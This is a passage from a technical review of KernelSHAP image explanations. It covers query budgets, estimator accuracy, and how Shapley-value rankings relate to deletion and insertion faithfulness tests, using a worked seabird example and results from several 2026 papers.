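The average value is more than six times its standard error with 25 regions, but less than a third of its standard error with 400. Halving the side of every square in a grid quadruples the number of regions and quarters the average value. To keep the same relative accuracy, the error must also fall to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many queries. The number of queries needed for a given relative accuracy therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of regions. This assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same, but in practice it may rise or fall when the segmentation changes.

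Getting the complete ranking right is practically impossible in all three rows. Real maps are usually less even, with a few large values and many near zero. The large values can then be clearly distinguished from the rest, while the order of the rest is mostly noise.

### Two queries per region are too few

The formula fails when there are barely more queries than regions. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly KernelSHAP performs in that case. They explain neural operators, networks that predict how a physical system, such as waves in shallow water, develops. The input might be the water's height at every grid point, and the output is the prediction at one chosen point. They treat the grid cells as players, usually set hidden cells to zero, and estimate each cell's Shapley value.

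KernelSHAP had a budget of two queries per cell, but never fewer than 1,024 in total. The table gives median results for two systems, the Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow) in one dimension and shallow water in two:

| Cells | Queries per cell | Burgers: correlation | Burgers: relative error | Shallow water: correlation | Shallow water: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.970 | 0.26 |
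| 256 | 4 | 0.946 | 0.32 | 0.927 | 0.48 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.050 | 28 | 0.136 | 9.2 |

The relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the reference values, so a map of zeros would score 1. With 1,024 cells, KernelSHAP's relative error was far above 1. The reference values are also estimates, from a different method with 300,000 queries, but their errors could hardly account for a result this poor.

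Stiller and colleagues report a similar failure with 512 queries for 256 cells. They attribute it to a regression that is "close to singular", meaning that the sampled coalitions barely determine some combinations of coefficients. Suppose two regions are visible together or hidden together in almost every sampled coalition. The regression can estimate the sum of their coefficients well, but the split between them depends on the few coalitions in which only one of the two is visible. If interactions with other regions distort the model's scores for those coalitions, one coefficient can come out far too high and the other far too low. The same can happen with larger groups of regions.

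Sampling coalitions in complementary pairs raises the number of queries needed to determine the coefficients. The constraint already fixes their sum, so a coalition and its complement together supply only one independent equation. Two queries per region are then just enough to determine the coefficients, leaving none to average out the errors.

The same arithmetic applies to images as to these physics models, because whether the sampled coalitions determine the coefficients does not depend on where the scores come from. A thousand superpixels and 2,000 queries would lead to the same nearly singular regression. The misfit $\sigma$ does differ. Stiller and colleagues describe most of their games as close to additive, meaning that the cells interact little. A classifier with stronger interactions would need more queries per region for the same accuracy.

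Their second set of tests supports this. They replaced the predicted number with an output that is 1 if the prediction is closer to its value for the real input than to its value for the baseline, and 0 otherwise. With four queries per cell, the correlation for the Burgers equation fell from 0.946 to 0.193. A classifier's probability can behave similarly, staying near 0 for most masks and near 1 for the others. The logit changes more gradually, so it may be easier to explain with the same number of queries.

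### A bound from information theory

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) establishes a limit on how few queries any method can use. It treats the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy communication channel. Picking one of $M$ equally likely explanations takes $\log_2 M$ bits of information. If a query supplies at most $C$ bits, then $T$ queries supply at most $TC$. The paper proves that if identifying the explanation takes more than $C$ bits per query, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, for any choice of masks and any analysis of the scores.

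The size of the message depends on what one wants to know. There are $\binom{50}{10}$ ways to pick the ten most important of 50 regions, which is 33 bits. A full ranking of 50 regions has $50!$ possibilities, or 214 bits. For a score that is a sum of region values plus Gaussian noise, a query supplies at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{variance of the sum}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

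If the noise has a tenth of the sum's standard deviation, each query gives at most 3.3 bits. Identifying the top ten regions then takes at least 10 queries, and ranking all 50 takes at least 65. People use far more queries than this in practice, so the bound rules out very little for 50 regions.

Karakaya and Ercetin show that the number of queries needed to estimate all $d$ values to a fixed precision grows at least in proportion to $d$. If only $k$ regions matter, finding them may take as few as about $k\log_2(d/k)$ queries divided by the number of bits each query provides. In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs found the right pair with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. A lasso needed more, and ordinary least squares, their stand-in for KernelSHAP, needed the most. Exhaustive search is infeasible for most images,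 but the lasso result suggests that KernelSHAP uses more queries than necessary when few regions matter.

The image experiments used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple artificial model that adds up the brightness of the pixels in a rectangle around her face, plus random noise. With 800 queries each time, the resulting map highlighted the face when the image was divided into about 60 superpixels, but not when about 10,000 individual pixels were used. If we suppose that the face covers a tenth of the image, finding it requires about 26 bits of information with 60 superpixels, or 0.03 bits per query, and about 4,700 bits with 10,000 pixels, or 5.9 bits per query.

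The next experiment fixed the budget at 300 queries and varied the number of superpixels. The correlation between the estimated map and the true one stayed high when there were well under 150 superpixels, dropped quickly as the number approached 150 and then 300, and eventually fell towards zero. This agrees with the bound, but one could predict much the same without channel capacity, because a linear regression with 300 superpixels and 300 queries has as many unknowns as equations. The model was also a plain sum with no interactions between regions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many superpixels a real classifier would allow.

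The theorem assumes independent noise in every query, but an ordinary classifier has none because the same mask always returns the same score. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore treat the difference between the class score and a simple sum as Gaussian noise, although it is a fixed function of the mask. They point out that Gaussian noise is the most damaging kind for a given variance, so real queries may carry more information than the calculation assumes. Querying all $2^d$ coalitions would leave no uncertainty. So for a classifier with fixed outputs, the result is a useful guide to how difficulty grows with resolution, but it does not prove that a particular map is impossible.

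The theorem also counts an explanation as wrong if even one region is wrong, which is much stricter than a deletion test. In one of the paper's experiments, interactions between pairs of regions replaced the noise, and the error rate no longer fell to zero. However, the experiment compared the results with each region's separate effect, leaving out the interactions. A region's Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates, includes half of each of that region's interactions, so even perfectly accurate Shapley values could have failed.

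### What extra queries do for the deletion score

Mistakes in the order of regions adjacent in the ranking have little effect on the deletion score. Swapping two such regions changes only one masked image in the sequence, the one where the first is masked and the second is not. In the seabird game, masking the water before the wing changes the sequence of scores from 4.5, 3, 1, 0 to 4.5, 3, 2, 0, and the deletion score rises from 2.08 to 2.42. This rise is a third of the 1-point change in that image's score, because there are three regions. With 50 regions it would be a fiftieth, and adjacent regions with similar values often have similar effects.

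This may be why the deletion score levels off early in the tests by Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*. Their method runs KernelSHAP on shapes instead of superpixels. It finds connected bright or dark areas at several scales, some nested inside others, and replaces hidden shapes with mid-grey. They varied the number of sampled coalitions on 200 images, half of them everyday photographs and half satellite pictures, and averaged the results over three networks:

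| Coalitions | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.264 | 0.871 |
| 64 | 0.248 | 0.873 |
| 128 | 0.245 | 0.875 |
| 256 | 0.244 | 0.875 |
| 512 | 0.244 | 0.875 |
| 1,024 | 0.244 | 0.875 |
| 2,048 | 0.244 | 0.875 |
| 4,096 | 0.244 | 0.875 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues chose 1,024 coalitions as their standard and describe the scores as flat beyond that, but to three decimals the scores don't change after 256. The running time kept rising up to 4,096, which suggests that for some images the sample still did not include every coalition. The Shapley estimates for those images were presumably still improving, but the average scores did not visibly change. If SHAP's default limit of ten regions was active, more coalitions could not have improved the order of any shapes beyond those ten.

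Changing the shapes had a much larger effect. With the budget fixed at 1,024, they varied how much a new shape may overlap with those already chosen, and the size bands from which the method selects shapes:

| Choice of shapes | Deletion score | Insertion score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 50% overlap, eight size bands | 0.244 | 0.875 | 3.1 |
| 10% overlap | 0.249 | 0.854 | 1.7 |
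| 90% overlap | 0.213 | 0.902 | 7.6 |
| Four equal size bands | 0.455 | 0.737 | 1.0 |
| Fifteen equal size bands | 0.275 | 0.853 | 1.6 |
| Eight logarithmic size bands | 0.194 | 0.898 | 7.7 |

The times include the deletion and insertion tests. Going from 32 to 4,096 coalitions improved the deletion score by 0.02, while changing only the size bands moved it by 0.26. Allowing more overlap admitted more shapes and improved both the deletion and insertion scores, even though each shape got fewer queries. In this range, coarseness was evidently a bigger problem than sampling error.

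But part of the difference may come from how they score the maps. Each version deletes its own shapes, one per step. For example, merging the seabird's face and wing gives one region with a Shapley value of 3.5. The water still has a value of 1, so it again goes last. The deletion curve now has only two steps, with scores of 4.5, 1 and 0. If both steps count equally, the deletion score is 1.63, compared with 2.08 for three separate regions, so the coarser map looks better although it contains less information. Plotting the curve against the share of the image masked gives 2.00, which removes most of the advantage. The rest comes from the missing point between face and wing.

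The same problem affects the comparison of two ordinary versions of KernelSHAP, both with 1,024 coalitions. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the deletion score was 0.223 with 50 superpixels and 0.406 with a crude division of the image by brightness. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but a fair comparison would mask the same number of pixels at each step for both versions.

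### Anatomical regions and cheaper queries

Choosing the regions well matters even more for three-dimensional medical scans, where each query takes seconds. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans. Each scan has about 62 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The user marks the part of the output to explain, and the method masks only the surrounding volume that can influence it. The method replaces the class score with a measure of the network's output inside the marked part, such as how closely it matches the output for the unmasked scan.

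They compare three ways of dividing this volume. The first uses whole organs, outlined by a separate network, and gives about nine regions. The second uses a regular lattice of blocks, and the third is a hybrid that cuts those blocks along the organ boundaries. The lattice and the hybrid typically have several hundred regions.

To choose the budget, Brioso and colleagues increased the number of coalitions and checked how much the values still changed, whether the regression was close to singular, and how well the fitted sum predicted coalitions left out of the fit. They settled on 1,000 coalitions for organs and 2,000 for the finer divisions. 1,000 is more than nine organs need, because querying each of the 512 possible coalitions once would give exact values. But for 400 regions, 2,000 queries are only five per region, not far above the level where KernelSHAP collapsed on the physics models.

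KernelSHAP can save time by reusing earlier results when the network processes a scan as overlapping patches and then combines the outputs. If a coalition leaves every voxel in a patch visible, the output for that patch is the same as for the original scan, so the software can look it up instead of computing it again. This does not change the explanation.

| Regions | Coalitions | Patches reused | Seconds per query | Total time |
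|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | 1,000 | 32% | 3.6 | 1 h 2 min |
| Regular blocks | 2,000 | 15% | 4.4 | 2 h 32 min |
| Blocks cut along organs | 2,000 | 30% | 3.6 | 2 h 3 min |

Reusing a fraction $h$ of the patches can speed up the calculation by at most a factor of $1/(1-h)$, which is about 1.5 for the organs and 1.2 for the regular blocks. This helps, but halving the number of coalitions for the organs would save more. An ordinary image classifier usually processes the whole image at once, so masking any region means running the entire network again.

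Brioso and colleagues also ran a deletion test on eight scans. They measured the average drop in the score as regions were masked from most to least important, scaled so that masking everything counts as a drop of 1. For the three scores that measure agreement with the original output, regular blocks did best, at 0.97 to 0.99, compared with about 0.90 for the hybrid and 0.75 to 0.77 for whole organs. But regular blocks can contain the lymph nodes that the network is supposed to outline, and removing those destroys the output. Brioso and colleagues warn that comparing divisions on these numbers is not entirely fair. A doctor who wants to know which surrounding anatomy influenced the network also learns little from a map that highlights the lymph nodes.

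### Better estimators for the same budget

One can also keep the regions fixed and try to estimate their Shapley values more accurately from the same number of queries. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on image classifiers with 9 to 16 regions, few enough to calculate the exact Shapley values. They used 30 images per game and budgets from just above the number of regions to 20,000 queries, or to the total number of coalitions if that was smaller. As their theorem predicts, adding terms for pairs of regions to the regression made no difference once they sampled coalitions in complementary pairs, but adding terms for triples reduced the error.

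The table shows how quickly the number of coefficients, and with it the minimum budget, grows:

| Regions | All coalitions | Single regions only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 9 | 45 | 129 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 14 | 105 | 469 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 136 | 696 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 |

A budget of 2,000 queries easily covers all triples of 16 regions, but only a small fraction of the triples of 50. This is also why Fumagalli and colleagues found only modest improvements in their games with 60 or more features.

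Among the existing methods they tested, only regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, or RegressionMSR, came close to their own. It first fits a set of decision trees to the sampled scores. Such a model can represent complicated interactions, and there are fast algorithms for calculating its exact Shapley values. The method then estimates how far these are from the values for the real classifier. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write this as

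$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v),$$

where $\hat v$ is the fitted model, or proxy. The equation is exact because of additivity, and sampling error enters only through the last term.

In the seabird game, suppose that the proxy has learned the separate effects of 3, 2 and 1 but has missed the overlap between face and wing. Its Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. The remaining game, $v-\hat v$, is −1.5 whenever both face and wing are visible and 0 otherwise, so its values are −0.75, −0.75 and 0. Adding the two sets gives the correct 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The correction is now easier to estimate, because the largest score left in the game is 1.5 instead of 4.5. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of this kind of correction is at most proportional to the square of the largest score, so the limit falls to a ninth. (In practice they use the same coalitions to fit the proxy and to correct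 it, and the proof does not strictly cover this.)

Thies and colleagues extended the approach to interactions as ProxySHAP. They tested it on 54 datasets, including images, and report lower errors than the previous best interaction estimators with both small and large budgets. A deletion ranking uses only the values of single regions, and the correction step reliably improves those estimates. For interactions among three or more features, it often makes the estimates worse unless the game is small. Their upper bound on the variance for single regions grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions, as does the standard error of KernelSHAP above.

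RegressionMSR isn't always better than KernelSHAP. Stiller and colleagues gave both the same number of queries, and these are the median correlations with the reference values:

| Cells | Queries | Burgers: KernelSHAP | Burgers: RegressionMSR | Shallow water: KernelSHAP | Shallow water: RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.850 |

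KernelSHAP was ahead in all four comparisons. But on shallow water, with 1,024 cells and 2,048 queries, it fell to 0.136 while RegressionMSR still reached 0.910. The reference values came from RegressionMSR run with many more queries, which may slightly favour that method. RegressionMSR seems safer when there are only two queries per region, and KernelSHAP seems better when there are plenty and the game is nearly additive. We can't tell from these results which would do better on a photograph with 50 superpixels.

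Sampling by leverage scores, which for KernelSHAP means drawing every coalition size equally often, comes with a guarantee. Fumagalli and colleagues restate a theorem by Musco and Witter: with a number of queries on the order of

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta}+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta},$$

the weighted squared error of the fit is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most $1+\epsilon$ times that of the best possible fit. So the cost of a good fit grows only slightly faster than the number of regions, not exponentially. But a good fit does not guarantee the right ranking.

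In the seabird game, the best fit has a weighted squared error of 0.75, and changing its coefficients by amounts $\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3$ that sum to zero adds $\frac23(\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\delta_3^2)$. The face leads the wing by 1 point, so they can swap places only if the extra error is at least $\frac13$, or 44% of 0.75. The wing leads the water by only 0.25, so an extra error of 2.8% is enough to swap them. Ruling out the second swap takes an $\epsilon$ 16 times smaller than ruling out the first and, once the second term dominates, 16 times as many queries. In general, the number of queries needed to separate two regions grows with the inverse square of the gap between their values.

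Estimates with a lower average error can rank the regions less accurately. Estimates of 2.65, 1.05 and 0.80 for the face, wing and water have a mean squared error of 0.08 and are in the right order. Estimates of 2.25, 1.10 and 1.15 have an error of only 0.015, but put the water above the wing. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore report the rank correlation and how many of the true top five regions an estimator finds, as well as the mean squared error. These two measures are better guides for choosing an estimator for a deletion test.

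## What KernelSHAP fits and what the deletion test rewards

More accurate Shapley values only help on a deletion test if Shapley values are good numbers to rank by. A simple argument says that they are, and that KernelSHAP is practically built for the test:

1. KernelSHAP learns about the classifier only from the scores of the image and its masked copies.
2. Its coefficients predict how far the class score falls when regions are masked.
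3. Masking the regions with the largest coefficients first therefore removes the largest predicted drops first.
4. The deletion test rewards rankings that lower the score quickly, so KernelSHAP should do well on it by design.

In *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), KernelSHAP had the best deletion score of all the methods compared, though with a large standard deviation.

Covert and colleagues point out that tests which remove features mirror the way removal-based explanations work, and warn that such tests can therefore favour some methods. However, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that, for insertion and deletion, "average coalition contribution is not identical to the best early prefix", where a prefix is the set of regions at the top of a ranking. A region may contribute a lot on average but be redundant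 with another region near the top, or it may matter only in one particular combination.

KernelSHAP and the deletion test use the same kind of query but minimise different quantities. Whether they favour the same ranking depends on the classifier and the image. Hama and colleagues found a condition under which sorting by Shapley value is optimal, and also an example where it isn't.

### Predicting the drop

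The claim that the coefficients predict drops in the score is correct, and a little algebra makes it exact. Suppose we mask a set of regions $R$ and leave the coalition $S$ visible. The actual drop is $v(D)-v(S)$, and the predicted drop is the sum of the coefficients in $R$. Because all the coefficients together add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$,

$$\sum_{i\in R}\beta_i-\bigl(v(D)-v(S)\bigr)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i.$$

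The right-hand side is the error that KernelSHAP squares and weights. Fitting the scores of masked images is therefore the same as fitting the drops in score from the intact image.

In 2019, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced infidelity, a measure that rates attributions by errors of this kind. It perturbs the input at random, uses the attributions to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared difference between the predicted and the actual change. The attributions with the lowest infidelity depend on how one draws the perturbations. It follows from the equation above that they are the Shapley values if one masks random sets of regions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and requires the prediction for the fully masked image to be exact.

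KernelSHAP minimises infidelity, a measure that involves removing parts of the image. Infidelity is low when the map accurately predicts the resulting drops in the model's output, whether they are large or small. A map can get a low deletion score by ranking first the parts whose removal causes large drops, even if its values predict the size of those drops very badly.

The third step of the argument also holds, as long as it refers to predicted drops. If the class score really were a sum of separate contributions, masking regions from the largest coefficient to the smallest would give the lowest possible curve, because the regions masked so far would always have the highest possible total. In the seabird game, the coefficients of 2.25, 1.25 and 1 predict this curve:

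| Regions masked | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| face | 2.25 | 3 |
| face, wing | 1 | 1 |
| face, wing, water | 0 | 0 |

Masking the face lowers the score by 1.5 instead of 2.25 because the face overlaps with the wing. The deletion test uses the actual scores, so the argument also requires the prediction errors to be too small, or too evenly spread, to change which order is best.

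### Two different objectives

Recall that KernelSHAP chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{S}\mu(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2,$$

subject to the constraint on their total. With one region masked per step, the best order $\pi$ for the deletion test minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}v\bigl(D\setminus\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\}\bigr).$$

This leaves out the two ends of the curve, which are the same for every order.

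| | KernelSHAP | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | one number per region | an order of the regions |
| Adds up | squared prediction errors | class scores |
| Coalitions between blank and intact | all $2^d-2$, or a sample of them | $d-1$, along one path |
| With 50 regions | about $10^{15}$ | 49 |

KernelSHAP treats a masked image scoring lower than its linear model predicts as an error, whereas a lower score is always better in the deletion test. KernelSHAP also fixes the weight of each coalition before the regions are ranked. With 50 regions, the 49 images on a deletion path have about 0.5% of the total weight in the full regression. Nearly all of this belongs to the two images with only one region masked or only one visible. The 45 images with 3 to 47 visible regions make up most of the deletion curve, but together they have less than 0.001% of the total weight.

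A change to the seabird game shows that the fit does not use the deletion sum. Suppose the water alone scores 2.5 instead of 1, and the face and wing without the water score 5 instead of 3.5. Water now noticeably raises the score by itself, but slightly lowers it when added to the whole bird. Both scores have risen by 1.5, and the two coalitions are complements.

Raising the scores of a coalition and its complement by the same amount never changes a Shapley value. A coalition's score counts positively for every region it contains and negatively for every region it lacks. Its complement has the same weights with the signs reversed, so the two increases cancel out. With all coalitions in the regression, KernelSHAP returns 2.25, 1.25 and 1 for both games. The deletion scores, however, do change:

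| Order of masking | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| face, wing, water | **2.08** | 2.58 |
| face, water, wing | 2.42 | **2.42** |
| wing, face, water | 2.42 | 2.92 |
| wing, water, face | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| water, face, wing | 2.58 | 3.08 |
| water, wing, face | 2.92 | 3.42 |

The Shapley ranking is the best one in the original game but not in the changed game. KernelSHAP's coefficients are identical in both games, so no rule for turning them into a ranking could find the best order both times. The only change in KernelSHAP's results is a worse fit, with the weighted squared error rising from 0.75 to 2.25. Reporting the error of the fit along with the map can therefore be useful.

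### Occlusion, LIME and RISE use the same kind of query

KernelSHAP shares this kind of query with many other methods. Covert and colleagues describe every removal-based explanation by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarises the results. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP can all use the same baseline and class score, and then differ only in how they summarise the results. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) likewise places all four among the methods that need only the model's responses to perturbed inputs.

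The summaries differ mainly in which coalitions they use and how much each one counts. In the original seabird game they give these values:

| Summary | Coalitions that count | Face | Wing | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | the intact image and those with one region masked | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Showing one region at a time | the blank image and those with one region visible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
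| Banzhaf value | all, equally | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Shapley value (KernelSHAP) | all, weighted by the Shapley kernel | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| RISE | all that show the region, equally | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.125 |

The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, averages a region's contribution over all coalitions of the other regions, weighting them equally regardless of size. It equals the Shapley value here because the game has no interactions among three regions.

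Covert and colleagues proved that one kind of regression produces every summary in the table except RISE. It fits a sum of values, one per region, to the scores of masked images, and only the weights on those images need to change from one summary to the next. Weighting just the intact image and the images with one region masked gives occlusion, equal weights give the Banzhaf value, and the Shapley kernel gives the Shapley value. LIME uses this regression too, but it lets the user choose the weights and can add a penalty that shrinks small coefficients.

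RISE averages the scores of the images that show a region, without subtracting the average score of those that hide it. If each region is visible with probability one half, independently of the others, its exact RISE value is the average score of all coalitions plus half its Banzhaf value. The average here is 2.625, so the face gets 2.625 + 1.125 = 3.75. Because the average is the same for every region, exact RISE and Banzhaf values rank the regions identically.

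If using masked images were enough to tie a method to deletion, all of these methods would be tied to it equally. It doesn't guarantee a good score, either. Danese and colleagues ran a deletion test on 92 photographs of industrial defects, with steps spaced so that the top of the ranking counted most. Lower scores are better:

| Map | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.793 |
| Occlusion | 0.818 |
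| KernelSHAP | 0.850 |
| Random | 0.927 |
| LIME | 1.130 |

LIME did worse than a random map, although it learns from masked images just as the others do.

The weights could still give Shapley values an advantage. Covert and colleagues tested this on 100 handwritten digits, using zeros as the baseline for both the explanations and the test. They tracked the classifier's loss instead of its class score, so a higher deletion result was better:

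| Summary | Deletion result (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10.29 |
| Average score when visible, as in RISE | 9.51 |
| Showing one pixel at a time | 8.36 |
| Banzhaf value | 5.64 |
| Occlusion | 4.80 |

They explain the Shapley value's lead by the fact that the test checks subsets of every size, as the Shapley value does. This explanation has some merit, because a deletion curve includes one image for each number of visible regions, and the Shapley value gives each number equal weight. The Banzhaf value and RISE instead give most weight to images with about half the regions visible. With 50 regions, 88% of all coalitions show between 20 and 30, so both methods depend very little on the nearly intact and nearly blank images at the start and end of a deletion curve.

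The experiment is weaker support than it looks, though. If the RISE-style average used independent masks with a probability of one half, its exact ranking would match the Banzhaf ranking. The gap between 9.51 and 5.64 would then come entirely from sampling error, and it is much larger than the Shapley value's lead over the RISE-style average. Also, coalitions of the same size can still differ from those in the deletion test, which uses only one coalition of each size, determined by the ranking.

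### Searching for the deletion itself

Other methods do minimise the class score directly. Fong and Vedaldi proposed one of the earliest in 2017, called Meaningful Perturbations, and named the task the "deletion game". The goal is to find a small part of the image whose removal makes the class score collapse. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, the method looks for the set of regions

$$S^*=\arg\min_{S}\; v(D\setminus S)+\lambda|S|,$$

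where $\lambda$ is the price of masking one more region. In practice it uses blurring as the baseline, lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 so that it can follow gradients, and adds terms that keep the mask smooth.

In the original seabird game, it is best to mask the face and wing together when the penalty per masked region is between 1 and 1.75. With a lower penalty it is best to mask everything, and with a higher one, nothing. Masking the face alone is never best, because it lowers the score by only 1.5, while masking both lowers it by 3.5, or 1.75 per region. The deletion game therefore produces a set of regions rather than a ranking, and even trying every penalty would not show whether to mask the face or the wing first.

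A greedy search produces a ranking. Gu and colleagues describe an insertion version, LIMA, which starts from a blank image and keeps adding whichever region raises the score most given the regions already visible. A deletion version would start from the intact image and keep masking the region whose removal lowers the current score most. In the changed seabird game, this masks the face first (leaving a score of 3), then the water (leaving 2), and finally the wing. This is the best order, and it differs from the one KernelSHAP's coefficients give.

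Trying every remaining region at every step takes $d(d+1)/2$ queries, or 1,275 for 50 regions, which is fewer than the 2,148 that the SHAP package uses by default for KernelSHAP. For 500 regions, the greedy search would take 125,250 queries, so it soon becomes slow as the regions get smaller.

Greedy search can also go wrong because, like occlusion, it gives low scores to regions that can substitute for each other, so it may select them late. Gu and colleagues address the corresponding problem for insertion, where two regions may help only when both are visible. Their method, TRACE, searches for a whole set of a fixed size rather than adding one region at a time. It scores random sets, keeps the best, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round. A greedy search can then start from the set it finds.

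### Training a network to rank

Searching separately for every image is slow. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), for example, looks for the order and size of the attributions that give the best test results on each image. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) measured MDA's running time at 13.6 seconds per image on a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches. The paper's own method, AHA, instead trains a second network to produce the maps, with the deletion and insertion scores as the training objective.

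The difficulty is that neural networks learn by following gradients, and a ranking has no useful gradient. Raising a region's value slightly usually leaves the order unchanged, so the deletion score doesn't change either. At some point the region overtakes another and the score jumps. AHA gets around this by making the ranking soft:

1. The explainer network produces a map, and AHA averages it within the squares of a grid to get one value per square.
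2. For every square and every position in the ranking, it calculates how well the value matches the position. The positions have evenly spaced target values, from 1 for the top down to $1/N$ for the last of $N$ squares.
3. It adds random noise, so that training tries out different orders, and divides by a "temperature" that controls how soft the ranking is.
4. It converts the matches to positive numbers and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. Every square is now spread over several positions, with shares that add up to 100%.
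5. To mask the top $k$ squares, it adds up each square's shares in the first $k$ positions and blends in that much of the baseline.

This technique is called Gumbel-Sinkhorn, after the type of noise and the rescaling procedure. Suppose there are only two squares, with values of 0.8 and 0.6, a temperature of 0.1, and no noise. The top position then consists of 73% of the first square and 27% of the second. If the first value rises to 0.9, the shares become 82% and 18%. An ordinary ranking would stay the same, but the soft mask changes slightly, and so does the classifier's score, which gives the explainer a gradient to follow.

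The training loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score. To limit computation, Schinagl and colleagues used only 16 points on each curve, and they varied the size and position of the grid so that the explainer would not overfit to one grid. AHA can also refine a map by taking a few more gradient steps on the image it is explaining. The table shows results for the predicted class on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines. TIS, included for comparison, masks patches of the image but does not optimise the two scores.

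| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.55 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.02 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.6 |

Optimising for the test clearly improves results on it, at least with refinement. Without refinement, AHA has a better deletion score than TIS but a worse combined score. TIS also beat both versions of AHA on two measures that AHA was not trained for. These dim the parts of the image that the map rates as unimportant, then record how far the class score falls on average and how often it rises. Unlike KernelSHAP, AHA also needs the classifier's gradients and a set of training images.

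Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take a similar approach with a simpler kind of soft ranking. They say they know of no earlier method that optimised the curves directly, although AHA had done so about six months before. Their method, Ra-NEM, also trains a network to produce the maps. For each training image it draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with a baseline, and adjusts the network to raise the class probability of the resulting image. Since every $k$ is equally likely, the average of these probabilities is the area under the insertion curve.

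Ra-NEM adds random noise to the pixel values before it selects the top $k$, so pixels near the cut-off are selected only some of the time. This is known as the Gumbel top-k trick. Each pixel in the masked image is either fully visible or fully replaced, but Ra-NEM calculates gradients using a smooth step instead of the sharp cut-off, so the gradients indicate which pixels the network should move up or down.

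Strictly speaking, Ra-NEM optimises insertion. Møller and colleagues treat insertion and deletion as equivalent when they share a baseline, but their deletion formula removes the *least* important pixels first. The usual deletion test removes the most important pixels first, and its best order can differ from the best insertion order. In the original seabird game, the best insertion order is face, water, wing, with intermediate scores of 3 and 4, while the best deletion order is face, wing, water.

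They tested Ra-NEM on four networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the insertion scores minus the deletion scores, compared with those of RISE:

| Network | Ra-NEM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 |
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 |
| **Average** | **0.494** | **0.422** |

Ra-NEM had the best average of the nine methods tested, but on VGG16 it came fifth and RISE came first. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM did worse there because, once trained, it predicts a map without trying any masks on the new image, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area. RISE queries the classifier thousands of times for each image. A method that optimizes for the test's objective can therefore still score worse than one that averages the scores of masked images.

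KernelSHAP does not appear in the main results for either AHA or Ra-NEM. The Ra-NEM comparison includes Grad-SHAP, which averages 0.343, but Grad-SHAP uses gradients, so its score is weak evidence of how KernelSHAP would perform.

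## When the Shapley ranking gives the best deletion curve

Hama and colleagues proved that no deletion order is better than the Shapley ranking for a family of models that includes logistic regression. They also built a game with three regions in which another order does better than the Shapley ranking on insertion. Both results assume that the Shapley values are exact and that the explanation and the test use the same regions, baseline and class score.

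### How interactions enter the two curves

The score of a masked image is the score of the blank image plus the interaction of each group of regions that is fully visible. A single region counts as a group, and its interaction is its separate effect. The seabird game has four interactions: 3 for the face, 2 for the wing, 1 for the water, and −1.5 for the face and wing together.

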